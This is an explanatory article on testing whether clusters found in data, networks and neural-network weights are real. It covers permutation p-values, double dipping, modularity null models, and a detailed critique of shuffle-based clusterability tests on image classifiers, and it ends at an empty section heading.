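# Testing whether clusters found in neural networks and AI-agent interactions are real

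## How a grouping is tested against chance

Cluster analysis uses an algorithm to sort items into groups whose members resemble each other, or connect to each other, more than they do the rest. Biologists use it to sort cells into types, and companies use it to sort customers. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it to look for parts that work together inside AI systems and for communities within populations of AI systems. In every field, the algorithms return groups even when the data contain none, so anyone who uses them has to compare the groups with what chance alone would produce.

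AI researchers group neurons, features and circuits. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds the products and turns the sum into a single number, its activation on the input given to the network. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so researchers also train a second model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, or candidate concept, which might be active on legal text or on the names of cities, for example. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the part that performs a task, such as working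 out whom a pronoun refers to.

Other work studies AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out many steps on their own and may interact with other agents on a forum or in a market. An interaction network records which agents interacted with each other. In Vazquez's (2026) terms, the agents are nodes, the connections between them are links, and a node's degree is its number of links. When links have weights, such as the number of replies, the sum of the weights on a node's links is called its strength and is used instead of its degree. A cluster in a network is also called a community.

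K-means and hierarchical clustering, two common algorithms, return groups even when the data have none, so their output is not evidence that groups exist. In K-means, the user chooses a number K, and the algorithm looks for the K centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Some placement of five centres always minimises this sum, so K-means with K = 5 returns five clusters even from a featureless cloud of points. Hierarchical clustering starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two nearest groups until one remains. Cutting the resulting tree at any height below the top gives a partition. Hennig (2015) notes in *Clustering strategy and method selection* that most clustering methods give no indication of a result's quality beyond the value of the quantity they optimise. Ansari and Pawanesh (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive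 Review of Core-Periphery and Community Detection Paradigms* that the communities found in the same network can change with the definition and the method.

### The parts of a test

A test needs a claim precise enough to be shown false. "These neurons form clusters" is too vague, but "the connections among these neurons fall inside groups more often than expected from the neurons' degrees" can be tested because it includes a quantity to measure and a baseline to compare it with.

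To test a grouping against chance, a researcher computes a number, the test statistic, on the real data and compares it with the same statistic computed on artificial data. The artificial data come from a null model, a procedure that generates data without the claimed structure while keeping chosen other properties fixed. The researcher runs the null model many times and computes the statistic on each result. This gives the null distribution, the spread of values the statistic takes when the claimed structure is absent. In a permutation test, the null model shuffles the labels, weights or time points of the real data.

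The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose that the null model has produced B datasets and that r of them do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is then

p = (r + 1) / (B + 1).

The ones are added to count the real dataset, which is one more draw from the null model if that model is true. Its statistic is then equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, and p is the chance that it ranks at least as high as it did. If none of 20 null datasets has a statistic as high as the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just under the customary threshold of 0.05 and is the smallest value 20 draws can give. If one null dataset has a statistic at least as high, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. A p of 0.01 requires at least 99 draws, and 0.001 requires at least 999.

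Many published analyses use r/B instead, which looks like the natural estimate but can be exactly zero. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) calculated how this affects the false-alarm rate. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, their formula gives a rate of 2/21, nearly double the nominal one. The harm grows with the number of tests. In their example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes receive a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect. Correcting for multiple tests cannot remove those 30, because a p-value of zero stays zero after correction. For shuffled data, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that (r + 1)/(B + 1) is exact if the shuffles are distinct from each other and from the original arrangement. If shuffles can repeat, as they usually can in practice, the formula is slightly conservative.

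A p-value does not measure how large a difference is. The z-score is the distance of the observed statistic from the null mean, in standard deviations of the null distribution, and the effect size is the difference in the units of the thing measured. In a hypothetical example, a network scores 0.45 on a measure of clustering, while 20 null networks all score below 0.45, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The p-value is 0.048, the z-score is 5 and the effect size is 0.05. If the null distribution were bell-shaped, a z-score of 5 would correspond to a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, but 20 draws provide almost no information about the shape of the far tail. Whether a difference of 0.05 matters depends on the network and on how the clusters will be used.

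For a given effect size, the z-score grows with sample size. If two groups' averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the z-score is about 0.5 with 50 items in each group and about 7 with 10,000 in each. Neural networks have thousands of neurons and features, so very small p-values are easy to get, and the effect size is often more informative.

### Testing groups on the data that produced them

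The most common mistake is to find groups in a dataset and then use the same dataset to test whether they differ. Statisticians call this double dipping, and it can be very misleading.

An ordinary t-test can show a large difference between two clusters even when the data contain only one group. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then split them at their mean, which is close to what K-means with K = 2 does to such data. The average distance of such a number from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the upper half has a mean near +0.80 and the lower half a mean near −0.80. Each half has a standard deviation near 0.60. The t-test divides the difference between the two means, 1.60, by its standard error, 0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.12. The result is a t of about 13, and a value of 2 is normally enough to declare a difference.

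More data make the problem worse. With 10,000 points, t is about 130. The effect size is also misleading, because the halves lie more than two and a half of their own standard deviations apart, which most fields would consider a very large difference. The t-test's arithmetic is correct, but its null distribution is wrong here because it describes groups fixed before anyone saw the data. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that the clustering step forces a difference between the groups, which the test then detects.

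Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated the problem on 2,000 simulated datasets, each containing 100 points of two-dimensional noise. They clustered each dataset into three groups and compared two of the groups with a classical test, which rejected the null hypothesis far too often. They also pointed to a function in Seurat, a widely used software package for single-cell biology, that tests clusters of cells this way.

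One remedy is to repeat the whole procedure, including the split, on data simulated from the null model. In the example, that means drawing 999 more sets of 100 normal numbers, splitting each at its own mean and computing t each time. Values around 13 are typical in these sets, so the real value no longer stands out. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, lists this approach along with conditioning on the clusters and using separate data to find and test them. Simulation is only as good as the model of "one group" that generates the null data. If a researcher simulates normal numbers when the real ones are skewed, the test may reject the one-group model because of the skew, even if there is only one group.

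Gao and her co-authors use conditioning, an approach statisticians call selective inference. Their p-value compares the observed difference only with those from datasets that would have led the algorithm to the same two clusters. Computing this in full would require unknown facts about the data, so they hold everything fixed except the distance between the two cluster means. They then consider sliding the clusters together or apart along the line that joins them, and work out at which distances the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one illustration, the observed distance is 4 and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. They therefore compare 4 only with the part of the null distribution above 2.8, where it is much less surprising than it would be against the whole distribution.

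This controls false alarms exactly, but the extra conditioning can reduce power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. The method also assumes independent items and normal noise of equal size in every direction. Activations are often skewed and correlated, so they may not meet these assumptions. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) eases some of the limits by replacing the rule "always merge the nearest pair" with a random choice that strongly favours near pairs. This gives a valid p-value at every merge and, in the paper's simulations, substantially more power than the earlier tests. A small amount of randomness barely alters the clusters, and the new method does not require knowing the size of the noise in advance. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) extends the conditioning to analyses that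 first remove outliers and select variables. Those steps also use the data, so a test that ignores them is double dipping as well.

Clustering one half of the items and testing on the other half does not make the test valid, as Gao and her colleagues showed. The items in the second half have no labels, so they can only be assigned to clusters using the same values that the test will compare. Suppose we split the 100 normal numbers from the earlier example into two halves. The mean of the first 50 is close to zero. If we sort the other 50 by whether they fall above or below that mean, the two resulting groups again have means near ±0.80, and t is about 9.

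Clusters can be tested on a second, independent measurement of the same items, because each item keeps the label it got from the first. Where no second measurement exists, data thinning can create one. The researcher generates artificial noise E with the same variance as the noise in the data X, clusters X + E and tests on X − E. For normal data the two copies are independent, so a value that is high in the first by chance is no more likely to be high in the second. *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) compares thinning with a selective test. When there was no real difference, both gave false alarms in 4.6 per cent of 500 runs. At one intermediate size of difference, thinning rejected the null hypothesis in 72.8 per cent of runs and the selective test in 44.8 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, since thinning tests the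 clusters of the noisy copy, which may differ from those the researcher wants to report.

Thinning also depends on knowing the variance of the noise. If the researcher sets it too low, the two copies stay correlated and the double dipping returns. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) argues that the problem is more basic, because the relevant noise is the variation within each cluster, which can't be measured without knowing the clusters. In practice, users split the data as if it had no clusters, even though the test is meant to determine whether it does.

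A valid test can show that two groups have different means without showing that they are separate clusters. Suppose 100 neurons' responses to a topic range smoothly from weak to strong. A researcher measures them on one batch of text, splits them at the mean, and compares the halves on a fresh batch. The fresh batch avoids double dipping, and the halves still differ because neurons in the upper half do respond more strongly. But the neurons form one continuous range, and the researcher chose where to divide it.

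### Modularity, and why random networks have it

In networks the usual test statistic is modularity, written Q: the share of connections inside clusters minus the share expected from the nodes' degrees alone. For a given division of a network into clusters,

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ],

where the sum runs over the clusters, L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number of links inside the cluster and d is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. Consider two triangles joined by a single link. There are 7 links in all, each triangle has 3 of them inside it, and the degrees in each triangle add up to 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. A division made without regard to the links scores about zero. The modularity of a network, as opposed to that of a particular division, is the highest score that any division of it reaches.

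Chance can raise that maximum well above zero, even in a network with no communities. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied random graphs, which have no communities by design because every pair of nodes has the same probability of a link. In a random graph of 200 nodes with a link probability of 0.02, a group of about 29 nodes has 8 links inside it on average. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes into seven such groups that the best division typically has about 36 links inside each group. Those seven groups hold about 63 per cent of all the links, compared with about 14 per cent for a random division, which gives a modularity of roughly 0.49.

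The same thing happened in networks with a few very well-connected nodes and many poorly connected ones. In large random graphs, modularity is higher when nodes have fewer links, and it falls roughly as the average degree to the power −2/3. A high Q in a sparse network is therefore almost no evidence of real clusters on its own, and Guimerà and his colleagues concluded that researchers must always compare it with the value for random graphs.

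A test against chance has to search for the best division in the null networks as well as in the real one. The procedure in *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* (Arthur, 2026) is to choose a null model, find the best-scoring division of the real network, generate many networks from the null model, find the best-scoring division of each, and compare the best scores. Scoring the null networks on the real network's division would repeat the mistake of the split at the mean, because the division would have been fitted only to the real network. Arthur also replaces modularity (Q) with a statistic that measures each group's surplus of links in standard deviations of the null model. Modularity lacks that adjustment and tends to favour groups of equal size.

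### The number of clusters and their stability

For points in space, as opposed to networks, a widely used comparison with chance is the gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) introduced in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*. It starts from W(k), the total spread within clusters when the algorithm makes k of them; with the usual squared distances this is the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster means. W(k) shrinks as k grows whether or not the clusters are real, so its size alone cannot settle the number. The gap statistic measures how much smaller it is than chance would make it:

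Gap(k) = average of log W(k) over null datasets − log W(k) of the real data.

The null datasets consist of points drawn uniformly at random from a box that spans the range of the real data. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes the default version, which first rotates the box to line up with the data's main axes. The original rule picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus a margin for simulation error. That margin is the standard deviation of the null values of log W(k + 1), multiplied by √(1 + 1/B), where B is the number of null datasets. Unlike the clustering algorithms being tested, the rule can indicate that there are no separate groups, by returning k = 1.

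The gap statistic also fails in known ways. In *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011) simulated two round clusters with centres five standard deviations apart, then moved points from one cluster to the other. The gap statistic detected both clusters until the larger had about six times as many points as the smaller, and only one beyond that. In data with 100 dimensions, the gap kept rising with k, so the method never selected a number of clusters. Neural network activations commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The gap statistic can also mislead because it compares the data with points scattered evenly in a box. A single lopsided or curved cloud can look more clustered than those points without containing a second group.

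Another approach starts without an explicit null model and checks whether similar clusters reappear when the data change slightly. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the general scheme. The researcher makes many altered copies of the data, by leaving out random points or adding a little noise, then clusters each copy and measures how much the results disagree. One measure is the share of points whose cluster changes once the labels have been matched up. The researcher then picks the number of clusters with the least disagreement. Because disagreement rises with the number of clusters even in data with no structure, the raw scores are biased toward few clusters. The usual correction is to divide them by the disagreement found in null data.

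A clustering that changes substantially when a tenth of the points are removed should not be trusted, but a stable clustering can still have the wrong number of clusters. Von Luxburg reports a theorem about an idealised K-means that always finds the best possible centres. If there is a single best placement of the centres, the result becomes perfectly stable with enough data, whether or not K is correct. It is unstable only when placements tie for best, as in a symmetrical dataset. Von Luxburg considers this largely an artefact of the idealisation. The K-means that people run starts from random centres and can get stuck in a worse solution. With two well-separated clusters and K = 3, it sometimes splits one cluster and sometimes the other, and this instability reveals that K is wrong. Even so, stability methods give mixed results in practice. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability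 Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with two elongated clouds of points in which three stability methods based on resampling chose four or six clusters under K-means. A method that instead shifted the points slightly at random chose two.

The problem is most serious where there are no clusters at all, because a stable division can then be an arbitrary cut through a continuum. Hennig's example is a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, evenly filled with points. K-means with K = 2 cuts it across the middle into two squares, and does so again on every fresh sample, with only a few points near the line changing sides. The cut is stable because the rectangle has a long side. There is no gap between the squares, and a point just left of the line is closer to its neighbour on the right than to the far end of its own square. The same happens with the normal numbers. Two fresh samples of 100 have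 means about 0.11 apart on average, so fewer than 5 in 100 points would change halves.

### What a rejected null model shows

Rejecting a null model in any of these tests shows only that the properties the model holds fixed are not enough to explain the statistic. Something other than clusters may explain it. Hennig notes that, for points in space, outliers, skew or correlation over time can each lead a test to reject a simple model of "no clusters". Hennig adds that a significant result for a clustering as a whole does not show that each cluster in it is real.

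In networks the choice of what to hold fixed is explicit. These are four null models that Arthur works through:

| Null model | What it holds fixed, on average | What a rejection rules out as a sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | The number of nodes and links | How densely connected the network is |
| Configuration model | Each node's degree | Some nodes having more links than others |
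| Gravity model | Each node's degree and the number of links at each distance | Near nodes linking more often than far ones |
| Random dot product graph | The number of links and the network's broadest patterns of connection | Those broad patterns |

Researchers can also use degree-preserving rewiring, which swaps the ends of links at random while keeping each node's number of links exactly the same. Another option is to generate the null data from a neural network with randomised weights.

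A loose null model can make a network without communities appear to have them. One example is a ring of 200 nodes, each linked to its two nearest neighbours on either side. Its modularity is about 0.83, by a formula that Guimerà and his colleagues derived for such rings. The random graph described earlier has the same number of nodes and nearly the same number of links but reaches only about 0.5, so a test against random graphs would overwhelmingly reject the null hypothesis. Yet the ring has no communities. Its best division cuts the circle into a dozen or so arcs, and moving every cut one place along gives an equally good division. A stability check would help here, since the cuts have no reason to fall in the same place twice, but it would not help with the rectangle, which has ends.

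Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2016), in *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, found that a network built without modules can have higher modularity than one built with them. They compared six artificial networks of equal density, three with built-in modules and three without. The network with eight modules had the highest modularity, but two of the networks without modules, a lattice and one in which links depended only on the distance between nodes, ranked above the networks with two and four modules. Brain regions also connect mostly to their neighbours, so the researchers replaced the standard null model with one in which short connections are already common. The modules they then found differed from those found with the standard model.

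The strictest null model is not always the best, because a model that holds enough of a network's structure fixed will also hold its communities fixed. Arthur gives this warning about the random dot product graph, whose broad patterns of connection may include the groups a researcher is looking for. A network may therefore have many communities and still show no more community structure than this null model, which has reproduced them.

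## Clusters of neurons tested by shuffling the weights

What a null model holds fixed matters as much in an artificial neural network as in a network of brain regions. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether the neurons of trained image classifiers form clusters, using shuffled weights as their null model. Their networks were small by today's standards, but the results show how such a test works and where it can mislead.

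Most of the experiments used multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an image, followed by four layers of 256 neurons each and ten outputs. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or items of clothing from a similar dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

### From weights to a normalised cut

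The researchers treated each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, as a node and linked neurons in adjacent layers. Each link's weight was the absolute value of the corresponding weight in the network, so −0.8 counted as much as 0.8. The graph contains no information about the pictures or the neurons' activations.

They then divided the neurons into 12 groups with spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of link weights, and let D be the diagonal matrix of the neurons' strengths. The algorithm finds the 12 eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron one coordinate, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar coordinates. K-means then uses these coordinates to divide the neurons into 12 groups, and it would return 12 groups for any network.

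The test statistic was the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(X) / vol(X),

where the sum runs over the clusters, W(X) is the total weight of the links that leave cluster X, and vol(X) is the sum of the strengths of its neurons. A low value means that the clusters are well separated. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by a single link, one link leaves each triangle and the strengths in each add up to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

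If we pick one of the k clusters at random, then pick a link end attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the link's weight, the probability that the link leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. For the triangles, this probability is 1/7. If we divided a network into 12 equal groups without looking at the weights, about 11/12 of the weight would leave each group, so the n-cut would be about 11.

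For the null model, the researchers made 50 copies of each trained network and shuffled the weights within each layer. They clustered each shuffled copy from scratch and computed its n-cut. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies has a p-value of 1/51, or just under 0.02.

### Results for image networks

The outcome depended heavily on the type of network and its training. The researchers pruned some networks during training, removing connections until 90 per cent of the weights were zero. Some used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Others had a penalty on large weights, based on either their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). The table gives averages over five networks in each condition.

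| Network and data | Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| | L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 ± 0.04 | 0 of 5 |
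| | L2 penalty | 8.05 | 10.25 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Plain | 8.19 | 3.82 ± 0.24 | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 ± 0.21 | 5 of 5 |

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture. In this analysis, its nodes are channels, each holding the output of one filter. VGG is a larger network of the same kind. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

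Multilayer perceptrons trained without a penalty on their weights were more clustered than the same networks with shuffled weights every time. Most of the small convolutional networks were not, and none were after pruning. Among the VGG networks, only those with both pruning and dropout passed this test reliably.

Six larger networks, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, all had lower n-cuts than the average of their 100 shuffles. The p-value was 0.01 for five of them and 0.02 for the sixth, Inception-V3. Although the p-values were similar, the effect sizes varied widely. ResNet-18 had an n-cut of 7.90 against 8.51 ± 0.28, so the share of weight leaving its clusters was about 5 percentage points lower than in the shuffles, with a z-score of about 2. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125 against 4.185 ± 0.001, which is a difference of half a percentage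 point with a z-score of about 60.

### One result in detail

To check whether the choice of 12 clusters mattered, the researchers trained more pruned perceptrons and divided them into other numbers of clusters, this time with 320 shuffles per network. With seven clusters, the ten networks trained on MNIST with dropout had an average n-cut of 4.222. Their shuffled copies averaged 4.712, with a standard deviation of 0.023.

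The difference is 0.490, or about 21 standard deviations. Each of the ten networks beat all 320 of its own shuffles, which gives each a p-value of 1/321, or about 0.003. Chance placement of the weights within layers therefore cannot explain the result.

Dividing by seven gives the share of a typical cluster's weight that leads out of it, which is about 60 per cent in the real network and 67 per cent in the shuffled copies. An arbitrary division into seven equal groups would give about 86 per cent. Most of the improvement over an arbitrary division, 18 or 19 points, also appears in the shuffles, so it comes from the algorithm's search and from whatever the shuffles share with the real network, such as its layers. The trained arrangement of the weights adds 7 points. The clusters are statistically unmistakable, but they are far from separate parts because most of their connection weight leads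 out of them.

Filan and colleagues also planted clusters in some networks before training. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the initial weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and strengthened those between neurons with the same tag to compensate. After ordinary training on MNIST and pruning, the n-cut with 12 clusters was 5.75, compared with 9.20 when the weights were shuffled. About 48 per cent of the weight ran between clusters, compared with 74 per cent in pruned networks without planted clusters. The test can therefore detect much stronger clustering than training produced without planting. Planting the clusters did not reduce the networks' accuracy.

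### Where the test failed

When divided into two clusters, none of the 40 pruned networks was significantly clustered. Those trained on MNIST with dropout had an n-cut of 0.332, slightly worse than the 0.323 for their shuffled versions. Filan and colleagues concluded that their findings hold as long as the number of clusters is not too small.

Arithmetic suggests why two clusters behave differently. If all the links had equal weight, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers would cut 65,536 links. The strengths would add up to 466,944 on the input side and 332,800 on the output side, giving an n-cut of 0.14 + 0.20, or about 0.34. This is almost exactly the value observed. The best division into two is therefore probably early layers against late layers. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change that division's n-cut, so the test would have almost no power.

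Some networks trained with the L2 penalty had an n-cut close to zero because a few neurons had almost no connection to the rest and could be separated by cutting very little weight. The researchers judged these values unrepresentative of the bulk of the network and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. This is reasonable, but it means discarding networks because of their test statistic. For a fair comparison, the same rule would have to apply to shuffled copies with tiny disconnected groups.

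Training networks to form clusters did not always make them more clustered than their shuffled copies. In one experiment, the researchers added a penalty that lowers the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of D⁻¹(D − A), which makes the network easier to divide. In small unpruned perceptrons, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93. But the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell further, from 10.04 to 8.14, and only one of ten networks beat all its shuffles. The penalty had changed the weights so much that placing them at random produced better clusters than training did. When the networks were also pruned, their n-cut was 5.51, against 6.31 for the shuffled copies, and seven of ten beat all their shuffles.

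The L1 row in the table shows the same effect more strongly. The L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many that are close to zero. When the weights are shuffled, the large ones probably form small, nearly isolated groups that are easy to cut out. In a trained network, they have to form paths from the inputs to the outputs, which holds the network together. A low n-cut can therefore result from a lopsided distribution of weights alone.

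### What makes the networks cluster

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters appear when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they put two digits side by side in one picture. In one version, both digits belonged to the same class, and that class was the answer. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could usefully process each half separately before combining them. After pruning, the n-cut for unrelated digits was 8.46, against 9.18 for shuffles. For matching digits it was 8.92, against 9.04. The larger gap for unrelated digits fits the hypothesis, but with pictures of clothing the two gaps were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.35.

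A network trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines had an n-cut between those of networks trained on either alone. If clusters came from handling different kinds of input, the network trained on the mixture should have been more clustered than both.

The researchers also trained networks on pictures of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 pictures, the networks learned nothing, and none was more clustered than its shuffles. With 3,000 pictures, longer training and no dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and were more clustered than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. That gap is at least as large as the one for plain pruned networks trained on real digits. Since memorising meaningless labels also produces clusters, the clusters are not evidence that a network has found meaningful parts in its task.

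### Uneven neuron strength as a rival explanation

Shuffling weights within each layer preserves the layer's set of weights, including the zeros left by pruning. It doesn't preserve the strength of each neuron, because it spreads strong and weak connections evenly. The test therefore compares a network whose neurons may differ greatly in strength with shuffled copies whose neurons have nearly equal strength. That difference could produce a significant result even if the network had no other structure.

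Neurons can differ in how many links they keep after pruning. The corners of MNIST pictures are almost always black, so weights from the corner pixels have hardly any effect during training and stay close to their small initial values. Pruning probably removes most of them. If a corner pixel keeps only one link, an algorithm can put it in the same cluster as the neuron it links to, and none of its weight will cross a cluster boundary. In a shuffled copy, each pixel keeps about 26 of its 256 links, and they usually lead to several clusters. A network with many nearly disconnected neurons can therefore have a lower n-cut than its shuffles without containing any larger communities.

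Filan and colleagues ran a stricter test that removes part of this explanation. They shuffled only the non-zero weights of pruned networks, which keeps every connection in place, so each neuron's degree stays the same. The real networks they examined still had a lower n-cut than these copies. But the copies were more clustered than fully shuffled ones, and with dropout the difference was large. Part of the original effect therefore came from which connections survived pruning, and part from where the large weights sat among them. Unequal degrees cannot explain the second part, but unequal strengths may still explain it.

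Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, describe the same mixture of effects in brain networks and give a formula for separating them. They used maps of the connections between human brain regions as fixed networks for a prediction task, and compared their performance with that of rewired copies. Rewiring changes which regions connect and also which connection carries which weight. If s is the score of the real network, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewired scores, and s̄ is the average score when the real connections stay in place but receive weights by the null model's rule, then

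(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ.

The left side is the usual z-score. The first term on the right is the effect of wiring, and the second is the effect of weight placement. Across 200 adult brains, the average z-score against a degree-preserving null model was 0.98, of which 0.70 came from wiring. Weight placement accounted for the other 28 per cent, and its share was 56 and 75 per cent under two other null models. s̄ has to be averaged over many draws, because using a single draw added noise of about one unit of z.

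The formula shows that the layer-wise shuffle tests different things in unpruned and pruned perceptrons. In an unpruned perceptron, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the shuffle can't change the wiring and the whole effect comes from where the weights are placed. In a pruned perceptron, the shuffle changes both the wiring and the placement of the weights. Filan and colleagues' stricter shuffle keeps the wiring and randomises only the weights, which gives the quantity needed to separate the two effects.

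### Null models that keep strengths

A null model that keeps each neuron's strength would test the rival explanation directly. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (Rubinov and Sporns, 2011) points out that brain networks often link every pair of regions with some weight, so degree hardly distinguishes one region from another. The paper introduced a null model that preserves weights and strengths as closely as possible. It also used a weighted form of modularity, in which the expected weight between two nodes is the product of their strengths divided by the total strength of the network.

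Keeping both is difficult, because moving a weight usually changes the strengths of the nodes involved. In one method that Bertamini and colleagues tested, a computer rewires the network, then repeatedly swaps weights between links to bring each node's strength back towards its original value. This preserves the degrees and the set of weights exactly, and the correlation between old and new strengths was at least 0.99. A popular shortcut, also meant to preserve strengths, assigns the largest weights to the links between the strongest nodes in a single pass. Its correlation was only about 0.88.

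The weighted configuration model instead treats a link of weight 5 as five links of weight 1, cuts all the unit links in half and joins the halves at random. If the weights are not whole numbers, the researcher first multiplies them by a large number and rounds. Silva, Kojaku and colleagues (2025), in *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks*, showed that the p-value then depends on the multiplier. If a trade network records flows in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, its modularity stays the same, but each link consists of 1,000 times as many unit links. Random fluctuations in the null networks average out, and the standard deviation of their modularity falls by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. The highest modularity that the null networks reach shrinks towards zero at the same rate, so almost any network becomes significant if the units of measurement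 are small enough.

This matters for neural networks, whose weights are fractions with no natural unit. Multiplying them by 1,000 could lead to a different verdict than multiplying them by 100. Filan and colleagues' shuffle avoids this problem because it moves the existing weights around without splitting them. If every weight were ten times larger, the weights in the shuffled copies would be too, and the n-cuts would stay the same.

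Silva and colleagues recommend working in two steps. The first places the links at random while keeping the degrees. The second gives each link a weight from an exponential distribution with mean

m sᵢsⱼ / (W kᵢkⱼ),

where m is the number of links, W is their total weight, and s and k are the strengths and degrees of the two nodes. The average and the spread of this distribution grow together when the units change, so the p-value stays the same. When the researchers applied the model to many real networks, modularity was significant in some and not in others. A version for neural networks would also have to keep the layers. Otherwise the null networks would contain links within layers and across several layers, which a perceptron cannot have.

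A neuron's strength is partly arbitrary, and even a perfect null model of this kind would not fix that. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function, but the neuron's strength and the n-cut both change. When Filan and colleagues trained networks with the eigenvalue penalty, they rescaled the neurons to a common size so that rescaling alone could not lower the penalty.

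### Whether the clusters do anything

These tests don't measure what the neurons do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested the function of clusters from similar image networks. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They ran every test both on clusters based on weights and on clusters based on correlations between the neurons' activations.

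The researchers measured the importance of a group of neurons by disconnecting it and recording how much accuracy the network lost on new pictures. They ranked each cluster against its 19 random groups and combined the ranks into one statistic, which is about 0.98 by chance and rises when unusually many clusters rank near the top. They also computed an average effect, which is above 1 when the typical cluster matters more than a random group.

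Clusters ranked near the top more often than expected by chance, but the typical cluster was not always important. In VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, clusters based on weights had a rank statistic of 2.54 and an average effect of 1.21, which corresponds to an accuracy loss about 50% larger than for random groups. In the smaller VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the rank statistic was 1.50 but the average effect was 0.68. A few clusters in that network were very important, while the typical one mattered less than a random group.

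The clusters did not specialise in particular classes of picture. If one cluster detected trucks, for example, removing it should hurt accuracy on trucks much more than on birds. But in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the average gap between the most and least affected classes was smaller when clusters were removed than when random groups of neurons were.

They found more coherence when they used optimisation to create a picture that excited a whole group of neurons at once. In the CIFAR-10 network, clusters based on activations responded to such pictures about twice as strongly as random groups. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because neurons already known to fire together should be easy to excite together. Clusters based only on weights do not have this advantage, and their average effects ranged from 0.87 to 1.10.

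Another problem is that the random groups match a cluster's size and layer but not the total strength of its neurons. If spectral clustering puts the strongest neurons of a layer together, removing that cluster will do more damage than removing a random group, whether or not its neurons work together. Random groups with the same total strength would be a fairer comparison. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) later combined the two kinds of test into a single procedure and concluded that image networks are often both highly clusterable and locally specialised. The small effect sizes suggest a more cautious reading.

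The clusters also depend on how similarity between neurons is defined. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped neurons by how they responded to changes in the input, and separately by how changes in their activity affected the output. Different measures of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but input-based and output-based clusters had little in common. Lange and colleagues also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, in line with Filan and colleagues' results.

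### Training networks to have clusters

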